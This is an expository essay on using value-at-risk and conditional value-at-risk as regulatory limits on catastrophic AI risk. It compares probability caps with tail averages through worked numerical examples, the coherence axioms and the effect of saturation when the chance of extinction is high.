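# Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk as limits on AI catastrophe

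## What a cap on the probability of catastrophe measures

Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk are two statistics that describe how badly a risky activity could turn out. Banks and insurers use them for financial losses. Value-at-risk is the level that losses have only a stated small probability of exceeding. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over a stated share of the worst cases. Either can serve as a limit on an activity, such as training or releasing an advanced AI system that might cause a disaster. The activity may go ahead only while the statistic stays under an agreed figure.

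Most people who wanted to limit the risk of an AI catastrophe would probably start with a simpler rule than value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk, such as requiring that the probability of catastrophe not exceed 1%. Some proposed thresholds for AI risk are probability caps of this kind. A probability cap is a value-at-risk limit stated differently, and whether it is met depends on how likely the catastrophe is, not on how bad it is.

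That matters because catastrophes differ widely in severity. Extinction is the death of every human being, about 8 billion deaths at today's population. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over the future while humans survive, and in principle it could happen without any deaths. A recoverable catastrophe kills a great many people or does enormous damage, but humanity can later regain the prospects it had before. A pandemic that killed a million people would be one example. A rule against "AI catastrophe" may cover any or all of these.

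### Losses, distributions and tails

In risk theory, a loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. Deaths are a convenient unit for extinction and pandemics, but an awkward one for disempowerment, which doesn't correspond to any particular number of deaths. A loss distribution is the set of possible losses together with their probabilities. The following invented distribution might describe the ten years after an AI system's release.

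| Loss (deaths) | Probability | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion | 0.3% | 0% |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss times its probability. The second row contributes 220 deaths, the third 5,000 and the last 24 million, for a total of a little over 24 million. This total is an average over many imagined repetitions of the decade, not a prediction of the death toll, and no row of the table has a toll of that size. The extinction row contributes nearly all of it.

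A quantile is a cut-off in a ranking. If all the cases are ranked from best to worst, the 99% quantile is the loss at which the cumulative probability reaches 99%. In the table that is 10,000 deaths, since the first row holds 97% of the probability and the first two together hold 99.2%. The tail is the set of worst cases, and the tail fraction, α, is the share of the probability that someone has chosen to include in it. With α at 1%, the tail consists of all of the extinction and million-death rows and 0.2 percentage points of the 10,000-death row.

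Finance writers often state the confidence level instead of the tail fraction, so a 1% tail fraction becomes a 99% confidence level. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), which applies these statistics to workflows that contain AI components, also does this and uses α for the confidence level. Here α always means the tail fraction.

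### Where probability caps come from

The idea began in investing, where the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule for choosing a portfolio in 1952. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes an investor who follows this rule as minimizing the probability of disaster while staying within a budget and keeping expected final wealth at or above a disaster level chosen in advance.

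Later versions reversed the rule, so that the investor fixes a tolerable probability of disaster and then looks for the best return within that limit. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) maximises expected final wealth, provided that the probability of ending below a "survival" level s is at most α. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (2000) identifies the safety-first investor's measure of risk as value-at-risk.

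Operations research, the mathematics of planning, also came to use probability caps, but for a different problem. A planner who insists that a constraint hold in every conceivable case (the reservoir never runs dry, the grid never overloads) may find that no affordable plan exists, so the planner accepts a small stated chance of failure instead. The technical name for this cap is a "chance constraint". *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) traces the first program of this kind to a 1958 paper by Abraham Charnes and co-authors. A year later, *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out a method for planning over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) defines the approach as one that "permits constraint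 violations up to specified probability limits".

Chance constraints have since spread to water management, chemical processing, control theory and electric power, according to Geng and Xie. Engineers use similar criteria for rare and serious failures. In *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, Rockafellar and Royset include failure-probability criteria among the tools a risk-averse designer might prefer to expected values.

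Arzac explains the survival level as the point below which investors must drastically change how they live or operate, as in bankruptcy. It is fairly reasonable for an investor to treat all losses beyond that point alike, because going bankrupt by a little or by a lot causes much the same upheaval. This is harder to justify for AI catastrophes, where a threshold of one million deaths groups together outcomes that range up to 8 billion deaths, 8,000 times the threshold.

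### Why the cap is a value-at-risk limit

Write L for the loss and D for the threshold, meaning the largest loss that does not yet count as a catastrophe. The probability cap is then

$$P(L > D) \le \alpha.$$

Value-at-risk (VaR) at tail fraction α is the smallest level that losses exceed with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L > x) \le \alpha\}.$$

With α at 1%, the VaR is 10,000 deaths, because the second row of the table is the first where the figure in the last column is 1% or less. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* gives the usual plain-language definition of VaR as the answer to the question "what is the maximum loss with a specified confidence level?" Here, "maximum" means the largest loss after excluding the worst 1% of cases.

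The cap holds exactly when VaR is at most D. The proof takes one line in each direction.

- If $P(L > D) \le \alpha$, then D is one of the levels x that meet the condition in the definition, so the smallest such level cannot be above D.
- If $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) \le D$, then losses exceed D no more often than they exceed the VaR, so $P(L > D) \le P(L > \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)) \le \alpha$.

(The second line requires a smallest level to exist. One does, because P(L > x) approaches its value at any point as x decreases to that point.) Geng and Xie note that the equivalence follows directly from the definition. Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014) treat VaR-constrained and chance-constrained programs as two forms of one model in *CVaR Approximation to VaR-Constrained Programs*.

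P(L > D) excludes losses exactly equal to D. Deaths come in whole numbers, so a rule against disasters of "a million deaths or more" needs D = 999,999. With D = 1,000,000, even a 50% chance of exactly a million deaths would pass if there were no chance of more.

When losses vary smoothly, as a bank's roughly do, any single value has probability zero, so it doesn't matter whether a loss exactly at the limit counts as a breach. Geng and Xie treat such a loss as compliance when they state the constraint and as a breach when they define the probability of violation. But in catastrophe scenarios with round death tolls, single values have positive probability, and this choice can determine whether the cap is met.

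A similar problem arises when a probability equals the cap exactly. Suppose the cap is 1%, and there is a 1% chance of extinction and otherwise no deaths. Losses exceed zero with probability 1%, which the cap just allows, so VaR as defined above is zero. Perrier's formula instead takes the upper end of the range when there is a tie, which here is 8 billion deaths. Both versions are in use, but only the lower one matches a cap of "at most α".

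### A 1.1% chance of a million deaths and a 0.9% chance of extinction

Suppose a regulator caps the probability of a disaster that kills a million or more people at 1%, and two developers submit plans. The first plan has a 1.1% chance of killing a million people, and the second has a 0.9% chance of killing everyone. Both plans are otherwise harmless.

The regulator must reject the first plan and accept the second. The first plan's VaR is 1,000,000 deaths, above the threshold of 999,999. The second plan's VaR is zero, because the probability of any loss at all is 0.9%, which is under 1%. So a plan with a 0.9% chance of ending humanity gets the best possible score, even though its expected loss is 72 million deaths, about 6,500 times the rejected plan's 11,000.

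Changing α does not fix the problem. A cap of 0.5% would stop both of these plans, but it would allow a 0.4% chance of extinction while stopping a 0.6% chance of a million deaths. Any other α would have the same defect for some pair of plans. Raising D does not help either. If D were set just short of extinction, the cap would no longer restrain disasters that kill a million people, or a billion. A regulator could set several caps, with stricter ones for worse disasters, but each cap would still not distinguish between more and less severe disasters within its own band.

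An example from Perrier's paper, in which AI-driven robots take over the picking of goods in a warehouse, shows how little VaR can reflect the severity of extreme failures. The time a pick takes usually follows an ordinary distribution, but with a small probability ε it follows a heavy-tailed distribution that represents rare and extreme failures. If ε is 0.5% and the tail fraction is 1%, extreme failures can make up at most half of the 1% of picks allowed to exceed the VaR, and ordinary picks can make up the rest. The VaR therefore can't rise above the level that ordinary picking times exceed about 0.5% of the time, whether an extreme failure lasts an hour or a century. Perrier reports the general criticism that VaR ignores the shape of the distribution beyond the cut-off, and presents conditional value-at-risk alongside it for that reason.

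A rule that includes such a cap can still account for severity. In the work of Arzac and of Charnes and Cooper, the cap accompanied an objective to maximise, and that objective can include severity. A planner who respected the 1% cap and also minimised expected deaths would reject the second developer's plan if another plan within the cap had fewer expected deaths.

A fixed cap α on the probability of ruin rules out any plan that exceeds it even slightly, however large the gain in expected wealth. Arzac shows that this conflicts with the continuity and independence axioms of utility theory, the standard formal account of consistent choice under risk, and that no utility function can reproduce the resulting order of preference. To choose consistently, investors who care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin must have a utility equal to their final wealth W when it is above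 the survival level, and to W minus a constant penalty when it is below. Because the penalty is constant, deeper ruin lowers utility only by lowering W.

However, a regulator who sets only a cap leaves the developer to choose W. The developer will presumably maximise revenue or the speed of progress, and is unlikely to give full weight to the deaths of 8 billion people. The cap is then the only part of the decision that accounts for the public's losses, and it limits their probability but not their size.

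### What can be said for the cap

Simplicity is an important advantage of a probability cap. Anyone can understand "no more than one chance in a hundred", remember it, and argue about whether the figure is too high. Specialists seem to like chance constraints for a similar reason. *Optimization under rare events* (2024) credits their long popularity partly to their "direct interpretation", and *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2021) calls them an intuitive way to model safety principles.

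The cap is simple to state, but both works warn that the computation is hard. Geng and Xie distinguish two difficulties. It is hard to check whether a given plan satisfies the cap, since the probability of a breach may depend on many uncertain quantities at once, and it is hard to find the best plan among those that do. A regulator who only approves or refuses what developers submit faces only the first difficulty.

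The only value judgment the cap also requires is which outcomes count as disaster. Disempowerment can be on the list without a death toll. If L is 1 when anything on the list happens and 0 otherwise, and D is 0, the formula works as before. One cap can cover several outcomes. Geng and Xie call the corresponding rule a joint chance constraint, because it requires all of the conditions to hold together with high probability. A single 1% cap on the whole list is stricter than a separate 1% cap on each outcome, since with three outcomes the separate caps could allow a 3% chance that at least one happens.

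A probability cap depends only on which outcomes are listed as catastrophes, so people who disagree deeply about severity can still reach the same verdict. One regulator may hold that extinction is 8,000 times as bad as a million deaths, based on the number of people killed. Another may hold that it is a billion times as bad, because of all the people who would never be born. Under a probability cap, they approve the same plans without having to discuss this difference. They would have to discuss it before calculating the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

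## Conditional value-at-risk and the axioms of coherence

People usually describe value-at-risk as a maximum loss, but it is also the smallest loss in the worst α share of cases. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, suspect that finance writers avoid the second description because it sounds odd. Someone concerned with the worst 5% of cases has little reason to look only at the mildest of them, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead averages the loss over all of them.

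### Three formulas for the same average

Take the invented ten-year distribution from the previous section, with α at 1%, and write v for its VaR of 10,000 deaths. The most literal formula for CVaR takes all the losses above v, adds just enough of the probability at v to bring the total to α, and divides by α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(E[L\,\mathbf{1}_{\{L>v\}}] + v\,\big(\alpha - P(L>v)\big)\Big).$$

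(The symbol **1** with a condition below it equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.) With the numbers put in, this gives

$$\frac{0.003\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 + 0.005\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.002\times 10{,}000}{0.01} = 2{,}400{,}502{,}000,$$

or about 2.4 billion deaths.

A second formula averages VaR itself over all tail fractions u from zero up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

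In the example, VaR is 8 billion for tail fractions below 0.3%, 1 million from 0.3% to 0.8%, and 10,000 from 0.8% to 1%. The integral therefore multiplies the same three losses by the same widths as before and again gives 2,400,502,000.

The third formula looks quite different. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced it in 2000 as a tool for optimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{E[(L-t)_+]}{\alpha} \,\right\}.$$

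Here (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. The formula gives the lowest total over all possible levels t.

| t (deaths) | Mean excess over t | t + mean excess ÷ 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,005,220 | 2,400,522,000 |
| 10,000 | 24,004,920 | 2,400,502,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 23,997,000 | 2,400,700,000 |

The total is lowest at t = 10,000, which is the VaR. Raising t by one death adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(L > t)/α from the second, so it lowers the total as long as P(L > t) is above α. The VaR is the lowest t at which P(L > t) is no longer above α. Putting t = v into the third formula and rearranging gives the first. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that all three formulas agree for any loss with a finite mean.

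When α is 100%, CVaR equals the expected loss. As α shrinks toward zero, CVaR rises toward the worst possible loss.

### Where a simpler definition goes wrong

When losses vary smoothly, CVaR is the mean of all losses at or above VaR, because those losses have a total probability of exactly α. In the example, though, losses of 10,000 or more have a total probability of 3%, and their mean is about 800 million deaths, a third of the correct CVaR. The mean of losses strictly above VaR, which have a probability of 0.8%, is about 3 billion, which is too high. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, distinguish CVaR from both of these means, which they call CVaR⁻ (including losses equal to VaR) and CVaR⁺ (excluding them).

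The simple mean is also unstable. If the tail fraction in the example moves from 0.79% to 0.8%, VaR drops from a million to 10,000, and the mean of losses at or above it falls from 3 billion to 800 million. CVaR moves only from 3.04 billion to 3.00 billion. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR never jumps when α changes slightly.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate a related mistake with payoffs, where low values are bad. Half of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half is at exactly 2. A common formula adds up the payoffs at or below the cut-off, weighted by their probabilities, and divides by the chosen share of cases. For the worst three quarters this gives 5/3, because the formula counts all the probability at 2 but divides by only three quarters. The correct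 answer is 1. As the share grows to include more good cases, the faulty average falls when it should rise.

An example from Acerbi and Tasche, here with deaths as the losses, shows a more serious fault. Two hazards each have a 0.6% chance of killing a million people, and they never strike together. With α at 1%, each hazard alone has a VaR of zero, so its simple mean is taken over all outcomes and comes to 6,000 deaths. Together, the hazards have a VaR of a million, and their simple mean is also a million, over 80 times the sum of the separate means. The separate CVaRs are 600,000 each, and the combined CVaR is a million, which is less than their sum of 1.2 million.

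A rule on "the average loss beyond value-at-risk" would therefore need to state its formula. The measure's names can also mislead. Some writers have used "expected shortfall" for other statistics, and Acerbi and Tasche avoid the word "conditional" because CVaR is not generally the mean loss given some event. In the example, no event defined by the size of the loss has a probability of exactly 1%.

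### The four axioms

By the late 1990s most banks and their regulators used VaR, but nobody had set out precisely what a measure of risk should do. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties and called any measure with all of them coherent. Here ρ(L) denotes the number that a measure assigns to an uncertain loss L.

Monotonicity requires that

$$L_1 \le L_2 \text{ in every case} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2).$$

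An activity that does at least as much harm as another, whatever happens, cannot be the safer of the two.

Translation invariance concerns a loss a that is certain to occur on top of the uncertain one:

$$\rho(L + a) = \rho(L) + a.$$

Adding a thousand deaths to every possible outcome must raise the measured risk by a thousand. The measure is then in the same unit as the loss, which is why banks can interpret it as an amount of capital.

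Positive homogeneity does the same for changes of scale. For any positive number λ,

$$\rho(\lambda L) = \lambda\,\rho(L).$$

Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, justify both this axiom and translation invariance on the grounds that shifting or scaling the loss should shift or scale the risk to match. Counting in thousands of deaths instead of single deaths should not change which plan is riskier. But the axiom also means that doubling the loss in every case exactly doubles the risk. Anyone who thinks two million deaths are more than twice as bad as one million has to build that into the loss numbers.

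Subadditivity is the axiom that has caused the most argument:

$$\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2).$$

The usual reason for subadditivity is diversification. Two activities seldom go wrong at the same time, so the risk of holding both should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, add a supervisor's reason. If each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, the supervisor wants to be sure that the bank as a whole does too. However, the axiom covers only the sum of two losses. If two AI systems could together cause a disaster that neither could cause alone, the combined loss would be more than L₁ + L₂, and subadditivity would not limit the excess.

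VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not subadditivity. This was easy to miss because VaR is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution, and textbooks often used normal examples. Acerbi and colleagues remark that this is not a merit particular to VaR, since under normality all such measures are proportional to the standard deviation, which is subadditive. A distribution with a 97% chance of no deaths and a 0.3% chance of 8 billion is very far from normal.

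### Why conditional value-at-risk satisfies all four

Three of the axioms follow quickly from the second formula. If a loss grows in every case, its VaR cannot fall at any tail fraction, so neither can the average of those VaRs. Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to each VaR, and multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies each VaR by that constant, so the average changes in the same way.

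Acerbi and Tasche use simulated cases to give a short argument that CVaR is subadditive. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cases, each with a loss from activity 1 and a loss from activity 2, and α is 1%. CVaR is then the mean of the ten largest losses. In the ten cases with the largest combined loss, the losses from activity 1 cannot add up to more than the ten largest losses from activity 1 overall, and the same is true of activity 2. So the CVaR of the combined loss is at most the sum of the CVaRs of the two activities.

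The argument fails for the simple mean of losses at or above VaR, because ties at the cut-off can bring the number of cases above ten, and the number can differ between activities. Acerbi and colleagues extend the proof to every distribution by counting a case at the cut-off as partly in the tail. In the ten-year example, the 10,000-death row gets a weight of 1/11 (0.2 divided by 2.2). The weights add up to exactly α, and the comparison works as it did with ten whole cases. CVaR is also the largest expected loss over a certain set of altered probabilities, by a related argument.

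How much this should count against VaR depends on how seriously one takes the axioms. Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure at all, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. They would accept a better set of axioms, but not one that allowed violations of subadditivity.

Even so, coherence alone can't justify choosing CVaR. The expected loss is coherent too, as Chapman and colleagues note, and so is the worst possible loss. The axioms count against a probability cap, but averaging over the worst 1% of cases rather than all of them needs a separate reason, such as a wish to give bad cases extra weight. Theorists have since looked for conditions that narrow the choice of risk measure. Amarante and Liebrich, in *Distortion Risk Measures*, study several, including "no reward for concentration", which Wang and Zitikis put forward in 2021.

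### A limit on conditional value-at-risk implies the probability cap

Suppose a regulator requires that CVaR at tail fraction α be at most D. Any plan that passes also meets the probability cap with the same α and D. CVaR averages VaR at α with VaR at smaller tail fractions, and the latter are never lower, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \le D,$$

and a VaR of at most D is the cap.

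The reverse does not hold. If D is 999,999 deaths, the ten-year example meets a 1% cap, because the probability that a million or more people die is only 0.8%. But its CVaR is 2.4 billion deaths, about 2,400 times D.

Planners in operations research have used this relation to get around the computational difficulty of chance constraints. Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro showed in 2006 that the CVaR limit is a convex and conservative approximation to the cap. "Conservative" means that every plan it accepts also satisfies the cap. The derivation starts from any level t below D. The ratio (L − t)₊/(D − t) is more than 1 whenever the loss exceeds D, and it is never negative, so

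$$P(L > D) \le \frac{E[(L-t)_+]}{D-t}.$$

The cap holds if the right-hand side is at most α, which rearranges to t + E[(L − t)₊]/α ≤ D. Choosing t to minimize the left side turns this condition into a limit on CVaR.

*Expected shortfall and beyond* (Tasche, 2002) reports that, among coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution, CVaR is the smallest that is never below VaR.

The difference in strictness can still be enormous. If a plan kills M people with probability p ≤ α and otherwise does no harm, its CVaR is pM/α, so the limit allows a probability of at most αD/M. With α at 1% and D at a million, the limit permits a 1% chance of a million deaths but only a 1 in 800,000 chance of extinction. This extra strictness is a drawback for a planner who wanted the cap and chose CVaR for convenience, but a regulator who worries about severity would presumably choose CVaR because of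 it.

A regulator who found the limit too strict could raise it, but would then lose much of the guarantee. A CVaR limit of a billion deaths implies only that the probability of more than a billion deaths is at most α. A plan certain to kill a million people would meet that limit.

### Why convexity matters

A measure of risk is convex if blending two plans never produces more risk than the same blend of their separate risks:

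$$\rho(\lambda L_1 + (1-\lambda)L_2) \le \lambda\,\rho(L_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho(L_2), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together imply this, so every coherent measure is convex.

VaR is not coherent, as Acerbi and colleagues show with two bonds. Each bond normally pays 100, but has a 3% chance of paying 70 and a 2% chance of paying 90, and the two never default together. Measured against a bond's expected value of 98.9, the VaR at a 5% tail fraction is 8.9 if an investor puts everything into one bond and 13.9 if they buy half of each. An optimiser that minimised VaR would therefore put all the money into one bond. CVaR favours splitting the money, which lowers it from 20.9 to 13.9.

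Under a VaR limit of 10, either bond alone would be acceptable, but an even mixture of the two would not. Acceptable plans can therefore lie in separate regions, and a search that improves a plan step by step may get stuck in a poor region. If the risk measure is convex and losses are convex in the planner's choices, any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall.

The third formula makes the search practical. With N equally likely scenarios, and a loss Lᵢ(x) in scenario i under plan x, the planner minimises

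$$t + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge L_i(x) - t,\;\; z_i \ge 0,$$

choosing x, t and the zᵢ together. If each Lᵢ depends linearly on x and the other constraints on the plan are linear, this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely even with many thousands of scenarios. A planner who has to stay under a CVaR limit while pursuing some other goal adds the requirement that the same expression not exceed the limit.

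These advantages apply to plans that can be blended, such as ways of dividing a safety budget between several precautions. They help little with a choice between releasing an AI system and not releasing it. Tossing a coin to choose between two plans does not blend them in this sense either. If one plan is certain to kill a million people and the other is harmless, the coin toss has a CVaR of a million deaths at a 1% tail fraction, the same as the worse plan's.

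Setting several limits at once can also make the computation difficult again. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study systems that evolve partly by chance and partly by a controller's choices. With a single kind of payoff, linear programming finds a suitable strategy in a reasonable time. With CVaR limits on several payoffs at once, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that the computing time of every known method can grow explosively with the size of the problem. A developer who had to meet separate CVaR limits on deaths and on loss of human control could face such a problem.

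## Does a tail average tell extinction from lesser catastrophes?

The main argument for CVaR over a probability cap is that the cap ignores how severe losses are beyond its threshold. Perrier says that CVaR, also called expected shortfall, can give a clearer picture of catastrophic AI outcomes. How clear a picture it gives of extinction depends on how likely the catastrophes are relative to the tail fraction.

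### A model with three outcomes

Suppose an AI system causes extinction with probability q, a lesser catastrophe with probability r, and otherwise no harm. Extinction has loss S, the lesser catastrophe has a smaller loss s, and at most one of them happens. The worst α share of cases then fills up in order of severity. Extinction takes as much of the tail as its probability allows, the lesser catastrophe takes as much as it can of what is left, and harmless cases make up any remainder. Averaging over the tail gives

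$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\begin{cases} S & \text{if } q\ge\alpha,\\[4pt] \dfrac{qS+(\alpha-q)s}{\alpha} & \text{if } q<\alpha\le q+r,\\[8pt] \dfrac{qS+rs}{\alpha} & \text{if } q+r<\alpha. \end{cases}$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's general formula for a finite list of scenarios gives the same result. Neighbouring lines give the same value at their shared boundary, so CVaR doesn't jump when q or r changes slightly.

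With α at 1%, and with deaths as the losses, the formula gives these figures:

| Risk | VaR | CVaR | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% chance of 1 million deaths | 0 | 900,000 | 9,000 |
| 0.9% chance of extinction | 0 | 7.2 billion | 72 million |
| 0.5% chance of extinction, 2% chance of 100 million deaths | 100 million | 4.05 billion | 42 million |
| 5% chance of extinction | 8 billion | 8 billion | 400 million |
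| 50% chance of extinction | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| 5% chance of extinction, 30% chance of 100 million deaths | 8 billion | 8 billion | 430 million |

The two risks with a 0.9% probability make the strongest case for CVaR. VaR is zero for both, while CVaR is 8,000 times higher for extinction. CVaR also corrects the result of the 1% cap applied to the two developers earlier. The plan with a 1.1% chance of a million deaths has a CVaR of 1 million, and the plan with a 0.9% chance of extinction has a CVaR of 7.2 billion. A CVaR limit between those figures would allow the first plan and stop the second, which is the opposite of what the cap did.

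### When the catastrophes don't fill the tail

Expected deaths also differ by a factor of 8,000 between the two 0.9% risks. The factor is the same because, when q + r is below α, every harmful case is in the tail and CVaR equals the expected loss divided by α. With α at 1%, CVaR is 100 times expected deaths, so both measures rank plans in this range in the same order.

The result holds for any number of outcomes, provided that none counts as a gain. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives CVaR times the tail fraction α as the sum of two terms. The first is the contribution to the expected loss from cases worse than VaR, and the second is VaR times the part of α that those cases don't fill. If the total probability of harm is below α, VaR is zero and the second term vanishes, so CVaR times α equals the whole expected loss.

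Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that thresholds for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons should rest on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, and add up the increases due to AI. For catastrophes with a total probability below α, a regulator who used CVaR instead would get the same expected harm divided by α.

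Anterola and colleagues link automated AI research and development to risks such as loss of control. They propose a threshold based on the rate of AI progress rather than on expected harm, because this kind of research isn't tied to one particular pathway to harm. CVaR would not solve this problem, since it needs the same probabilities and losses as expected harm.

### When extinction fills the tail

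Once the probability of extinction reaches the tail fraction α, CVaR saturates at S, the number of deaths from extinction, and can rise no further. At a 1% tail fraction, a 5% chance of extinction and a 50% chance both give a CVaR of 8 billion deaths, because everyone dies in every one of the worst 1% of cases.

VaR does not distinguish the two risks either. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) notes that CVaR is higher than VaR unless VaR is already the largest possible loss. VaR is the largest possible loss here, so CVaR equals VaR. The probability of catastrophe, which is what a cap limits, does distinguish the two risks, because it is ten times higher for one than for the other.

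Suppose someone spends a safety budget to minimise CVaR. A precaution that cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 5% would save 3.6 billion lives in expectation but leave CVaR unchanged. A precaution that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation but lower CVaR by 800 million deaths, so it would get the whole budget.

Lesser catastrophes also have no effect on CVaR when extinction alone fills the tail. Adding a 30% chance of 100 million deaths to a 5% chance of extinction adds 30 million expected deaths but doesn't change CVaR. If extinction and the lesser catastrophe fill the tail together, only part of the lesser catastrophe's probability is included in CVaR. In the table, the plan with a 0.5% chance of extinction also has a 2% chance of 100 million deaths. That 2% could rise to 99.5% without raising CVaR, because only half a percentage point of it falls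 in the tail.

Expected loss and the worst case are the two extremes of CVaR. In the three-outcome model, CVaR with a fixed tail fraction ranks plans as expected loss does while catastrophes are rare, and as the worst case does once extinction is likely enough. Křetínský and Meggendorfer call worst-case analysis of a probabilistic system "typically unreasonably pessimistic".

CVaR saturates easily when the list of scenarios is short. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an example with four equally likely scenarios and a tail fraction of one eighth, where CVaR equals the loss in the worst scenario. Rockafellar and Uryasev expect the same in planning problems with several stages, since the first stage may have only a few scenarios. If a regulator asked experts for twenty scenarios and weighted them equally,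 each would have a probability of 5%. At a 1% tail fraction, one extinction scenario would set CVaR at 8 billion deaths, whatever happened in the other nineteen.

Saturation also requires a worst possible loss. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, studies a model without one. A control parameter, such as the computing resources assigned to training, fluctuates around a critical value. The loss is zero while the parameter stays below that value, but above it the loss jumps and can be arbitrarily large. If crossing becomes more likely in such a model, the worst 1% of cases become a more extreme selection of the crossings, and CVaR keeps rising. For example, suppose that doubling any large loss divides the chance of exceeding it by four. Raising the probability of crossing from 5% to 50% then multiplies CVaR by about 3.2. (With a heavy enough tail,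 the expected loss is infinite and so is CVaR.)

Deaths cannot exceed the size of the population. Counting future generations would raise S, but it would not remove saturation as long as every extinction is assigned the same loss.

This difference matters when borrowing methods from other fields. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) trains decision-making systems to minimise CVaR, with a very small tail fraction because its subject is catastrophic risk. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same approach, which extrapolates the far tail from less extreme losses. A small tail fraction makes sense if there is always a worse loss further out, but for extinction it makes CVaR saturate sooner. At a tail fraction of 0.01%, CVaR stops responding to increases in the chance of extinction once that chance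 reaches 1 in 10,000. A larger tail fraction, or a different weighting of the tail, would delay or soften this effect.

### The probability cap implied by a CVaR limit

If extinction is the only possible catastrophe, a plan meets a CVaR limit of C, where C is below S, exactly when

$$q \le \frac{\alpha C}{S}.$$

With α at 1% and C at a million deaths, the highest permitted chance of extinction is 1.25 in a million, or 1 in 800,000, as before. For extinction alone, the CVaR limit is therefore a cap on probability. The regulator could get the same result by writing "the chance of extinction must not exceed 1.25 in a million", which people would understand more easily.

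This cap on the chance of extinction depends only on the product αC. A limit of 100,000 deaths with a 10% tail fraction would set the same cap, because αC is 10,000 in both cases. That product is also the expected number of deaths from extinction that the regulator is willing to accept.

When other catastrophes are possible, the CVaR limit does more than an extinction cap, since it also implies a cap on the probability of every other death toll above C. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one definition of a global catastrophe that starts at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. With α at 1% and C at a million deaths, the implied caps for these two death tolls are as follows.

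| Deaths | Highest permitted probability, if this is the only catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 in a million |
| 800 million | 12.5 in a million |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a million |

A plan cannot use all of these allowances in full, because they share a single budget of 10,000 expected deaths. A plan with half the permitted chance of extinction uses 5,000 of that budget, and could add at most a 0.05% chance of 10 million deaths.

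This budget is a limit on expected loss. If every possible catastrophe kills more than C people and every other outcome is harmless, CVaR is at most C exactly when the expected loss is at most αC.

- The worst α share of cases contributes α times CVaR to the expected loss, and this cannot be more than the whole. If the whole is at most αC, CVaR is at most C.
- If CVaR is at most C, so is VaR. The only possible loss that low is zero, so the tail contains every harmful case. The expected loss is then exactly α times CVaR, which is at most αC.

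So if a regulator used CVaR only to approve or refuse plans, and set the limit C below the death toll of the smallest catastrophe, it would reach the same verdicts by limiting expected deaths to αC. Saturation would not change any verdict, because a saturated plan fails under both limits.

A limit of C deaths on the tail average does not cap the probability of a toll of C or less. A limit of a million deaths would allow a plan certain to kill 10,000 people. Anterola and colleagues report that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic above 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is 1/200 of that toll.

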